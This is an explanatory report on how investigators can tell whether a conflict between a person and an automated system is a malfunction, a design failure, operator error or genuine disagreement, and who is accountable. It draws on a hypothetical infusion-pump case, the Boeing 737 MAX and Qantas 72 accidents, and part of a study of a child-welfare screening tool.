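# Deciding whether a conflict between a person and an automated system is a disagreement or a malfunction, and who answers for it

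## What it means for a person and an automated system to conflict

A person and an automated system conflict when they observe, interpret or act on the same matter in incompatible ways. The system may be an autopilot, a drug pump, a car's braking software, the controller of a chemical plant or a program that scores benefit claims. The operator is the person working with the system at the time, and the deployer is the organisation that put it to use and set the operator's rules. When a conflict ends in harm, or nearly does, somebody has to decide whether the system failed, the operator erred, or both acted soundly and still differed. That decision affects who must explain the outcome and who pays for it.

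In an invented case, an infusion pump on a night ward is feeding a blood-pressure drug into a patient's arm. At ten past three the pump sounds its alarm for a blocked line. The nurse checks the tubing and the arm, sees nothing wrong, silences the alarm and goes on to the next bed. At four a colleague finds the patient's blood pressure low and much of the dose still in the syringe.

Those facts have at least four possible explanations. If the pump's specification requires the alarm to sound again after two minutes when the pressure in the line stays high, and a software bug kept it quiet, the pump malfunctioned. If the pump worked as its makers intended, but they set the threshold so low that the alarm goes off whenever a patient bends an elbow, and the nurse had already answered it thirteen times that night, the problem is a design failure. If any competent colleague with the same half minute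 to spare would have lifted the blanket and found a closed clamp, it is operator error.

Or suppose the pressure had risen only a little. A rise of that size sometimes comes from a blockage and sometimes from the patient lying on the arm. The pump's threshold was sensible, and the nurse had good reason to think the patient was lying on the arm. Experienced colleagues would have split over what to do, since clearing the line can release a sudden surge of the drug. This conflict is a genuine disagreement. It ended badly, but the other choice might have too.

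### Observation, interpretation and action

A useful definition of conflict has to cover all four stories without choosing between them. One from He Wen, a process-plant safety engineer, comes close. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines a conflict as a difference in how the operator and the system observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. Usually, different observations lead to different interpretations, which lead to different actions. But the two can also interpret identical observations differently, and Wen allows for a direct clash of actions as well.

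The doctoral thesis behind that article, Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, plays this out on a simulated tank that separates oil from gas. A pressure transmitter feeds the automatic controller, while the operator reads the oil level off a separate gauge. Ten minutes in, sand in the crude has fouled the transmitter and the controller raises an alarm for a high level. The operator sees a normal level on the gauge and flushes the transmitter clean. Nobody touches the valve, so the conflict never gets past observation. Later the transmitter shows the level rising while the operator sees it falling, and now the controller closes the valve as the operator opens it. They fight over it for about seven minutes until the valve breaks. Twenty seconds after that the tank overflows. (The "operator" was really a second, simpler controller, so the simulation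 illustrates the definitions and is no evidence about how people behave.)

Wen also puts observation conflict into a formula. Suppose the oil level has a normal value, the one that any sound observer would read. Then:

machine's reading = normal value + sensor fault + cyberattack

person's reading = normal value + human error + sabotage

Subtract the person's reading from the machine's, and the normal value drops out:

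difference = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

Suppose the true level is 0.50 m, the transmitter has drifted upwards by 0.04 m, and the operator reads the gauge 0.01 m too low. The transmitter reads 0.54 m and the operator reads 0.49 m, so the difference is 0.04 − (−0.01) = 0.05 m.

An investigator who has only the two readings can tell from a gap between them that something is wrong, but not where. A gap of 0.05 m could come from an error in the transmitter alone or in the operator's reading alone. If both readings are 0.03 m too high, the gap is zero and there is no conflict, even though both are wrong.

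Because the person and the system share one normal value, every observation conflict is by definition the result of a fault. The difference between them is, in Wen's words, "just the abnormal additions by the conflict causes", so without those abnormalities the two must agree. "Fault" here is an engineering term for a departure from normal, and it need not imply blame. Sand in crude oil is a fault in this sense. The "human error" in the formula is also not always the operator's. Wen's list of causes includes a wrongly connected wire, which corrupts the sensor's reading and would normally be a technician's mistake.

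Real readings also scatter a little. Wen's thesis therefore counts a gap as an observation conflict only when it exceeds one standard deviation, which is 1 cm in the simulated tank. Under the thesis's assumptions, ordinary scatter would exceed that threshold about a third of the time. Neither the person nor the system is at fault for such a gap, but it is hardly a disagreement either, since there is no position to defend and a second reading will usually settle it.

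Genuine disagreement can therefore arise only at interpretation or action. Suppose the pump and the nurse on the ward have the same reading, a line pressure 60 mmHg higher than at midnight. The pump's rule classifies any rise over 50 mmHg as a blocked line. The nurse, who can see the patient, concludes that the patient is lying on the arm, so the two conflict even though their observations are identical.

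Wen's thesis gives two incompatible accounts of interpretation conflicts. Wen first attributes them fundamentally to people and machines using different functions to get from observation to interpretation. Soon afterwards, Wen claims that all conflict disappears when there is no noise, a word Wen stretches to cover sensor faults, logic errors and human misunderstandings. But two different functions will give different answers to at least some noise-free inputs. The first account is better, and it fits a comparison in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which credits machines with precise observation and programmed logic, and people with imprecise observation and a more comprehensive understanding. If that is roughly true, the machine deserves more trust than the person in measuring pressure, though the person may deserve more trust in interpreting it.

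Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, expect "reasonable disagreements" between people and AI systems to become more common. In these cases, both sides can justify their analysis and have to talk the matter through, much as two specialists would. They suggest that definitions based on conflicting control inputs, such as a driver and a driving assistant steering different lines through a bend, may miss this kind of conflict. They describe their theory as preliminary, and there is still little evidence about humanlike conflicts with machines.

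### When two actions pull towards different states

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, who study pilots and autopilots, define conflict in terms of what the two parties do. In *What the heck is it doing?*, two actions conflict when they tend to take the system to different states and the clash matters for safety or for the mission.

Two agents controlling an aircraft can conflict in different ways. In a conflict of knowledge, both may want to fly at 5,000 feet, but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000, so one descends and the other climbs. In a contradiction of goals, they agree that the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, but one wants to climb to 6,000 and the other wants to descend to 2,000. Agents can also conflict when their goals are compatible in principle but require the same scarce resource, as when the engines cannot supply enough thrust for one agent's climb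 and the other's turn. Of these, only the conflict of knowledge requires at least one agent to be mistaken about the world.

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, count this as an advantage over the older habit of looking for human error. Calling something an error requires a norm, but procedures are not always written down, and operators also change them, sometimes for safer ones. A conflict "exists without any norm or truth", which is nearly the opposite of Wen's shared normal value.

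An experiment by Dehais and colleagues suggests that an observer can identify a conflict without a norm, but needs one to say what kind of conflict it was. Thirteen volunteers steered a ground robot up to a target to read the messages painted on it. In the middle of the task the experimenter triggered a low-battery signal, and the robot turned for home by itself, as its designers intended. Nine of the thirteen kept trying to finish the identification, and eye-tracking showed that none of the nine looked at the battery indicator during this time. Their actions and the robot's were directed at different states, which is enough to call it a conflict without judging anyone. But Dehais and colleagues also write that the nine should have let the robot go because the briefing had told them to, and that judgment depends on a norm.

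People in conflict with an automated system cannot always tell whether it has malfunctioned. In July 2011, a team was testing an unmanned helicopter when it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over by hand. While trying to land, the pilot happened to fly over the first waypoint, and the software marked it as reached. When the rain stopped and the automatic plan resumed, the helicopter followed the plan and headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to go to the first and, as Pizziol and colleagues recount, began to panic and took the behaviour for a failure.

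Operators can also miss a conflict. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) reports a simulator study in which ten pilots met three situations where the autopilot changed its behaviour without a clear signal. Eight did not notice the first, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the last, but only one claimed to have understood it. One definition that Wen quotes from computer engineering requires the parties to know that their goals contradict each other. Under that definition, the eight pilots had no conflict, which seems a good reason to drop the requirement.

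### Rejecting the machine and following it

The nurse's silencing of the alarm was an override, which is an operator's decision to reject or reverse what a system recommends or does. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), includes the ability to intervene in its definition of human oversight. Whether an operator has that ability depends on who may take control from whom. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish an agent that can seize a control another agent is using from one that cannot have a control seized while using it. If both agents can seize the control, they may keep taking it from each other indefinitely. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control software pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it. Wen therefore uses the term "action conflict" only where the machine has at least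 equal priority. By that standard there was no action conflict on the ward, because the nurse could silence the pump at will and the dispute was about what the pressure meant.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which the operator doesn't check easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator knows of the evidence but follows the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. Both forms require contrary evidence to be available, so a pilot who is misled by a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it is not showing automation bias. They cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that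 was not on fire. Of the pilots given this advice, 75 per cent followed it, while 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated recommendations after seeing them err, even when they are more accurate than human judgment. A nurse who discounts a pump's fourteenth alarm of the night after thirteen false ones may have learned that its alarms are unreliable. Calling this aversion would require showing that patients do better overall when nurses heed the alarms. A single override is weak evidence of aversion, just as a single act of compliance is weak evidence of automation bias.

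### Who has to decide, and for what purpose

Several bodies may have to classify the same conflict for different purposes. In aviation, the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) similarly commits hospital safety teams to learning and improvement. The *Patient Safety Incident Response Policy* of one care provider, Clinical Partners, leaves blame, liability and cause of death to claims handlers, employers, professional bodies, coroners and the police.

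A regulator of medical devices would ask whether other pumps of the same model need repair. A civil court decides whether somebody owes the family compensation, and a criminal court decides whether somebody deserves punishment. All three processes can run at once. In the case of Elizabeth Dixon's death, which was not mainly about automation, the UK government listed proceedings before the medical and nursing councils, a civil suit against a nursing agency and a police inquiry into possible manslaughter charges, alongside an independent investigation.

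These purposes can conflict in practice. Coroners have a statutory duty to find out how a person died, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in March 2026 that some had complained of "inadequate" safety reports from hospitals. Those reports were meant to examine systems, not to answer the coroners' question. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, also found that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of review a hospital chooses. "Operator error" in a learning review may therefore mean little more than that a step went wrong, but a court may read it as a finding that the nurse was at fault.

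Accountability, the duty to explain a decision or outcome and bear the consequences, also takes more than one form. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could control, so it matters whether the nurse had a fair chance to do better. Legal liability depends on what the law assigns, and a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. Organisational accountability belongs to the deployer, which bought the pump, chose its settings and decided how many patients one nurse would watch at night.

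The pump cannot bear any of these responsibilities. Wen notes that machines have no value judgement, and *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for predicting errors from the design of interfaces, treats many human–machine conflicts as conflicts between a system's designers and its users. Blame differs from the other responsibilities because it is a reaction, the act of holding something against someone, and people often blame someone well before anyone has worked out the rest. A hospital can owe the family a full explanation and a large sum of money even when nobody on the ward deserves blame.

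## The categories a conflict can be sorted into

The four explanations of the silenced pump alarm correspond to four different findings: malfunction, design failure, operator error and genuine disagreement. These do not cover every case. In a coordination breakdown, the person and the system each behave as expected on their own, but one is acting on incorrect information about what the other is doing. When there is too little evidence to tell what happened, the finding should be "undetermined".

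| Category | Test for membership | Example | Typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The system did not do what its specification requires. | A corrupted file makes a drug pump deliver twice the dose on its display. | Design failure, if nobody looks up what the specification required |
| Design failure | The system did what its makers built it to do, and that was wrong for the situation. | A benefits program spreads a seasonal worker's summer wages over the whole year and reports an overpayment that never happened. | Operator error, if a caseworker approved the result |
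| Coordination breakdown | Each side behaved as expected alone, but one had a false picture of what the other was doing. | A car hands back the steering with only a small change of icon, and the driver believes it is still steering. | Operator error, because the driver "should have been watching" |
| Operator error | A competent peer with the same information, time and tools would have acted differently. | A plant operator opens the wrong one of two clearly labelled valves. | Genuine disagreement, if the operator gives a good reason afterwards |
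| Genuine disagreement | The system worked as intended, the person's position was competent, and the two still differed. | A triage program rates a patient's chest pain as low risk, and the doctor admits the patient anyway. | Operator error or design failure, depending on who turned out to be right |
| Undetermined | The surviving evidence fits at least two categories, and no available test can separate them. | A driver says the car accelerated by itself, and the car kept no record of the pedals. | Operator error, by default |

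Whether a failure is a malfunction or a design failure depends on the specification, the document that sets out what the system must do. A nurse can't tell from a pump's silence whether it has a bug or its makers wanted fewer alarms. The only way to tell is to check the specification, and if it doesn't mention repeat alarms, that omission is itself a design failure.

One accident can involve a malfunction, a design failure, a coordination breakdown and an operator error. Genuine disagreement is harder to combine with the others, because it requires both the person and the system to be sound on the point in dispute. It should also remain after an explanation. If a nurse would have accepted an infusion pump's blockage reading on learning how the pump detects blockages, the conflict was a misunderstanding.

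### Two taxonomies of automation failure

Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and the engineer Greg Jamieson wanted more realistic failures in experiments on how people cope with automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they argue that definitions of failure that were too narrow or too broad had made such experiments hard to interpret.

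*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) starts its taxonomy with elementary failures, in which the automatic system itself produces missing or wrong output because of a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. Systemic failures arise between parts, as when a bad sensor feeds a working controller, two automatic systems work against each other, or a controller compensates for a failing component so well that nobody notices the failure. In a human–automation interaction breakdown, the design makes the system hard to work with, for instance by hiding its mode or blocking an action the operator urgently needs. The taxonomy separates all of these from human and organisational slips, such as setting the automation up wrongly, misunderstanding its logic or handling it badly because of fatigue.

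Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, classify failures by mechanism. They borrow from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into skilled routine, rule-following and knowledge-based reasoning. In a basic failure, a sensor, data link or motor does not work as it should, much like a slip of the hand. A design-induced failure resembles a rule that someone applies correctly in the wrong circumstances. Their example is a device on the 737 MAX that opened the cockpit door automatically when cabin pressure dropped. When a panel blew out of one aircraft in January 2024, the door swung open and blocked a lavatory door. Their other classes are coordination failures, where people cannot observe, understand or control what the automation does, and systemic failures, where several automatic functions interfere with each other or compete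 for the operator's attention.

The two schemes classify a faulty sensor differently. Van Paassen and colleagues call it a basic failure of the automation. They concede that an engineer might not count sensors as part of the automation, but operators lose the function either way. Skraaning and Jamieson call it a systemic failure, because the automation itself was working correctly but received faulty input. An investigator who uses either scheme therefore has to say first what "the system" includes. Neither scheme has a category for genuine disagreement, since both are built on the assumption that something has failed.

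The taxonomy drew fifteen commentaries, several of them hostile. Mica Endsley, a specialist in what operators know about their situation, objected that the taxonomy doesn't separate causes from effects, that its list of slips puts the blame on the operator, and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different types of failure. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson reply that a taxonomy sorts things and was never meant as a causal model, and that their list of slips includes poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload. They agree with Endsley that evidence of different responses is missing, and they are running simulator experiments to look for it.

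Their answer on blame is right about the wording, but it doesn't explain why the slips are a separate category. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* points out that a person's wrong idea of a system may come from its design, as with Tesla's "autopilot", or from training that doesn't match the system, as on the 737 MAX. If so, the slip belongs with the other problems that automation causes.

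In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) worries that such labels will be used to assign blame after an accident. Investigators would inspect the technology if the label was "automation failure" and the operator if it was "human performance challenges", but neither label would lead them to examine the organisation that bought the system or the agency that approved it. Skraaning and Jamieson may never have meant their labels for that purpose, but "intent does not prevent it from being used that way". Chiou also wants categories that can overlap. For example, Skraaning and Jamieson count it as a slip when operators don't know the automation because they were poorly trained, but a clearer interface might have made most of the training unnecessary, which would make it an interaction breakdown too. Applying both labels would require the trainers and designers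 to discuss the problem together.

In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson accept part of this. They reworded some entries to guard against misdirected blame and said they support a just culture, in which people are punished for recklessness but not for honest mistakes. They resist further broadening, because a category that includes every bad outcome no longer distinguishes anything. That worry about breadth is fair, but it isn't a reason to keep categories from overlapping, and they put at least one accident in two categories themselves. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines jet stalled on its approach to Amsterdam after the automatic throttle wrongly went into landing mode and cut the power. They list this accident both as automation working outside the conditions it was designed for and as an unexpected or hidden mode.

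There is some evidence that other people can use the headings. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from driving studies into the taxonomy, classing 82 as interaction breakdowns and only two as systemic failures. But this does not show that a second team would sort the same events the same way, and an inquiry would need evidence of that before it relied on the labels.

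### Faults and insufficient functions in cars

The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262, the standard for "functional safety", covers electrical and electronic systems that depart from their design intent, whether through a broken part or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification left out a situation or because the sensors and algorithms are not good enough to handle it. It also covers misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee.

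Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty motorway just before a steel bridge. If a cracked circuit board made the radar register an echo where there was none, the event falls under ISO 26262. If the radar correctly detected the bridge but the software misclassified it as a stationary lorry, the event falls under ISO 21448. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss such "phantom braking" under a third category, coordination failure, because the driver has no quick way to override the brakes. The same event can involve both the software's mistake and the missing override, which need different repairs.

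In this report's terms, an ISO 26262 problem is a malfunction and an ISO 21448 problem is usually a design failure. Engineers use the standards to decide which hazards to look for before a car goes on sale, but the standards don't determine who is to blame after a crash. A manufacturer's statement that investigators "found no fault" may be accurate under ISO 26262 without ruling out a problem under ISO 21448.

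### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The aircraft carried MCAS, new software meant to improve its handling when the nose is high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The trouble began with a malfunctioning sensor. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The day before, an engineer had replaced the left vane, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The test after installation should have caught an error of that size, but the engineer did not record the results.

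MCAS acted when the angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully up. It used one angle-of-attack vane at a time and did not compare the two. With the left vane reading high, all three conditions were met as soon as the pilots raised the flaps. Skraaning concludes that the automation worked flawlessly as its designers intended and became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signal. The aircraft would have appeared to be on the edge of a stall from take-off onwards while it climbed and accelerated normally, so that person would have concluded that the sensor had failed. The MCAS rules included no such check, which is a design failure.

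Boeing had also made MCAS stronger during development. At first, each activation could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement, so reaching the limit would have taken seven uncorrected activations. Boeing raised the figure to 2.5 degrees, which reduced the number to two. The company had classed an unintended activation as "major", a rating that did not require its most rigorous failure analyses. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time.

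The warnings in the cockpit pointed the pilots to a different problem. At lift-off the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Soon the two airspeed displays differed by 9 knots and the two altimeters by 230 feet. A light warned of a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. The US regulator had certified a design that included a message saying the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the crew never saw it because the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional extra that Lion Air had not bought. The missing message was a second malfunction, since the software departed from its specification.

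The manuals did not mention MCAS. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active. The checklist that would have led the crew to cut off the electric trim describes a stabiliser that keeps moving by itself. This one moved for a few seconds, stopped when the captain trimmed the nose up, and started again about five seconds after the captain released the switch. The crew could reasonably have believed they had an airspeed problem and a heavy aircraft. This was a coordination breakdown, and it fits the view in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that automation can perform as designed and still endanger a flight when the interface leads the crew to misunderstand what is happening.

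After the flaps came up for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain countered it every time. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the constant trimming. The next activation took the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As MCAS kept activating, the pull on the column rose to 103 pounds, well over the 75 pounds that the regulations allow, and the aircraft crashed.

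These facts support several labels, and people chose different ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) summarized the Indonesian findings in its headline as a mixture of design and pilot failures. In the same article, Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the US Federal Aviation Administration, read them as confirming that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the regulator had failed to catch it. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes how French and American investigators criticized that report. The US accident investigator, NTSB (2022), took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopians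 had left them out of the report. Boeing also faced lawsuits and a criminal case.

"Sensor fault" and "design failure" are both correct for the Lion Air crash. MCAS would have stayed off with an accurate vane, or with the same faulty vane and better software rules. Boeing later changed the software so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once per event. Van Paassen and colleagues put the permitted difference at 5.5 degrees, and the Lion Air vanes differed by almost four times as much. An airline can use the finding of "sensor fault" to repair one aircraft, but "design failure" is more useful to everyone else because another vane in a large fleet will eventually give a wrong reading.

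"Pilot error" is the weakest of the three labels, though it has some basis. More than three and a half minutes passed between the captain's first call for the airspeed procedure and the first officer starting to read it out. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty vane, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But that crew had talked to the engineer about the sensor and had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the aircraft diving, and they still needed 12 activations to find the solution. Their captain's log entry mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switched-off trim, so the next crew had less information. Neither Lion Air nor the Indonesian rules required a captain to describe how the aircraft was handling when passing over control. Calling this operator error would require evidence that competent peers would have done better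 with what this crew had, and the earlier flight does not provide it.

### Qantas flight 72

Wrong angle-of-attack data had also pushed an aircraft's nose down ten years earlier, without any serious argument about the pilots. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly lost height, throwing people around the cabin. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, according to RealKM's *Are the claims of “psycho automation” in regard to Qantas flight QF72* (2017).

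Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the aircraft's electronics mislabeled some data, so numbers describing something else arrived as angles of attack. The false values lasted only a moment, and the flight computers filtered out such jumps by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike that arrived just as the hold ended could get through, and the computers then responded to a stall that wasn't happening.

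Like the MAX case, this one combined a malfunction, the mislabelled data, with a design failure, the gap in the filter. But Boeing's design was worse. Airbus had built a check that a rare pattern of errors defeated, whereas MCAS had no check on its sensor and acted on an error that lasted the whole flight. Boeing also relied on the crew to diagnose the failure within seconds, which Airbus did not. When a designer relies on pilots as the last safeguard, almost any failure of the design can also look like a failure of the pilots.

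### Systems that learn from examples

For MCAS, an investigator can check each condition against a written rule. A model that has learned to find tumours on X-rays has no written rules for what it must answer for a particular patient. Its developers trained it on labelled images until it did well enough. Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder mentions two related problems that the engineer Missy Cummings raised about machine vision: regulators set no requirements for it, and in one case a vision system discarded sensor data that did not match its expectations. It is hard to call that a malfunction without a requirement for how the system should have handled the data.

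A developer can specify how often the model may be wrong, and under which conditions. Suppose the X-ray model must miss no more than 5 per cent of tumours in adult patients. If the hospital sees 200 such patients with tumours in a year, the model can miss about ten and still meet that limit. A radiologist who sees a tumour where the model reports none may be looking at one of those ten. In that case the model is wrong about the patient but working as intended, and if other competent radiologists could have read the image either way, the conflict is a genuine disagreement.

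Suppose the model misses 14. If its true miss rate is 5 per cent, chance would produce 14 or more misses about 13 per cent of the time, so 14 is weak evidence that the model falls short of its specification. Chance would produce 22 or more only about once in two thousand such years. At 22 misses, the hospital can conclude that the model doesn't meet its specification, which this report defines as a malfunction even if every line of code runs correctly. An engineer working with ISO 21448 would probably call it a performance insufficiency. The two terms differ only in wording as long as the finding includes the requirement and the number of misses.

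The total can also hide a design failure. Suppose the model misses exactly ten of the 200 tumours, but six of those ten are among the 20 patients with a pacemaker. Its miss rate is then 30 per cent for them and about 2 per cent for everyone else. The model meets its specification to the letter, and the specification is wrong, because it let an average stand in for a group that the model can hardly read. (Anyone who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. Six or more misses out of 20 would happen only about three times in ten thousand at the promised rate, so this group would still stand out after a few dozen such checks.)

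An error rate does not excuse every error either. If the hospital's software fed the model a blank image and the model reported healthy lungs, nobody should count that among the ten expected misses. The same goes for an output that changes because someone installed the wrong version of the model or scaled the images incorrectly. These are ordinary malfunctions in the system around the model, and investigators can often find them by running the original image through the approved version. If the model's answers are partly random, they have to run it many times and check whether the disputed answer falls within its usual range.

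When the developer has promised only "high accuracy", a single wrong answer can't show whether the system malfunctioned or worked as intended, because there is no specific requirement to check it against. Unless the errors form a pattern, as they did with the pacemakers, the finding has to be "undetermined", and the developer and the hospital must explain why the specification is missing.

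## Testing whether the system was at fault

An investigator should examine the system before judging the operator, because people can easily destroy evidence about the system accidentally. A restart can wipe a pump's memory, and an overnight update can replace the software that was running when a patient was harmed.

The examination has six steps: preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the system received and what the operator saw, replay the system on those inputs, compare its readings with independent ones, look for the same pattern elsewhere, and check earlier complaints. No single step can rule out a fault, and all six can miss an intermittent one.

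### Preserving the evidence

Somebody should take the ward's silent pump out of use without resetting it, copy its event log, and write down the software version, the alarm threshold and every other setting. They should also check its clock. If the clock is four minutes fast, an alarm logged at 3.14 sounded at 3.10, and that difference may change the conclusion about whether the nurse was at the bedside at the time.

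Waiting can destroy as much evidence as a reset. Suppose the pump stores only its latest 2,000 events and records about 400 a day. If the ward puts it back into use, new events will overwrite the record of that night in about five days, perhaps before the investigators first meet.

Repairs can also make it harder to test whether the system was at fault. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, studied the alerts that doctors and nurses saw in the electronic records of Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. One rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a common heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol. By the time the researchers looked, hospital staff had corrected the rule and made several other changes to it, so nobody could measure the correction's effect. The researchers also warn that a software upgrade or a revised list of drug codes can break a working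 rule or fix a broken one. Testing the current version may therefore reveal little about the version running at the time of the conflict.

Good data can settle the basic facts quickly. When a Canadian Cyclone helicopter crashed in the Ionian Sea in April 2020, killing all six people on board, its flight data recorder released automatically and searchers recovered it within hours. About six weeks later, according to the US Navy's Naval Safety Command, Canadian officials announced that the pilot's inputs had conflicted with the autopilot's. But such a conflict could still be a design failure, a coordination breakdown or an operator error.

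Some equipment keeps no lasting record. In one crash that the NTSB investigated, the pilot reported an "awful lot of control wheel weight" and then said the aeroplane was "really wanting to pitch down bad for some reason". The aeroplane hit a house about two miles from the runway. Examiners found no sign that the engines had failed before the impact, and the flight controls were still connected. But the autopilot's programming unit could not retain data without power. The evidence was therefore consistent with either an intermittent autopilot fault or a working autopilot.

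A short bench test does little to rule out an intermittent fault. If a fault appears on average once in 200 hours of running, a ten-hour test will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. An investigator who put the chance of such a fault at 20 per cent before the test should lower it only to about 19 per cent after a clean result. Heat, cold or vibration may bring the fault out sooner, if the investigator can guess which of them matters and enough of the unit survived the crash to be tested.

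Sometimes only the manufacturer holds the record, as when a car or a pump sends its data straight to the company's servers. The investigator should ask for the raw file, an explanation of its fields and a list of anything the company left out. If the company sends only a letter reporting "no fault found", nobody outside the company can check the claim, so the letter cannot rule out a malfunction. A court may be able to order the company to hand over more data, but only if the company has not deleted it.

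### What the system received and what the operator saw

For the next step, investigators need two timelines, one of the data going into the system and one of what reached the operator. They often have a good version of the first but have to guess at the second. An "alarm on" entry in the pump's log may record only that the processor sent a signal to the loudspeaker. If the loudspeaker was broken, the log would look the same even though the nurse heard nothing.

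A cockpit camera can supply much of the second timeline. An air-ambulance aeroplane that crashed into the sea off Hawaii in 2022 carried one, and the NTSB used its recording to establish that a large display had not worked at all during the flight, or on the last four flights in the recording. About 13 minutes into the flight, the captain's attitude display, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, went black. The recording also caught the tone that sounds when the autopilot disconnects. An investigator who had only the aircraft's movements might have assumed that the attitude display was working and wondered why the pilot lost control.

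Reconstructing what was in front of the operator can disprove a claim that a warning was there, but it cannot establish what the operator noticed. Only eye-tracking showed that the nine volunteers who struggled with their robot for control never looked at its battery indicator.

### Replay

In a replay, the investigator runs the system again, first on the inputs it received and then on corrected ones. The investigator then compares both results with the original output to narrow down the cause.

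| Run on recorded inputs | Run on corrected inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as on the day | Different output | Bad inputs led to the output. |
| Same output as on the day | Same output again | The inputs were not the cause. The program either has a repeatable bug or is doing what its makers intended. |
| Different output | Any | The replay lacks something that mattered on the day, such as a hardware fault, a setting, the timing of signals or an element of chance. |

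A replay of the Lion Air flight would belong in the first row. That result would suggest that the faulty vane contributed to the conflict, but it would not rule out a fault in the software that relied on it.

In the second row, the investigator has to check the specification, because a program with a bug will repeat the same error in a replay. If the ward's pump stayed silent again when replayed, that would not show whether it had malfunctioned.

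Replay is also limited when the system controls something. If MCAS had stayed off the first time, the aircraft would have flown a different path and every later reading would have been different. The recorded inputs are therefore valid only until the replayed output first differs from the original. After that, the investigator needs a simulator, and the result depends on how accurately it models the aircraft and the pilots.

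### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is the most informative field study of people working with a malfunctioning system. It used a kind of replay to examine what call workers at a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a program's risk estimates were wrong. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave them the program, which estimates risk from government records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health.

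The program uses two models. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other predicts whether somebody will report the child again. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

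Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the program had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Live database queries were returning zeros instead of the real counts, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most were equal or very close, but some were far apart.

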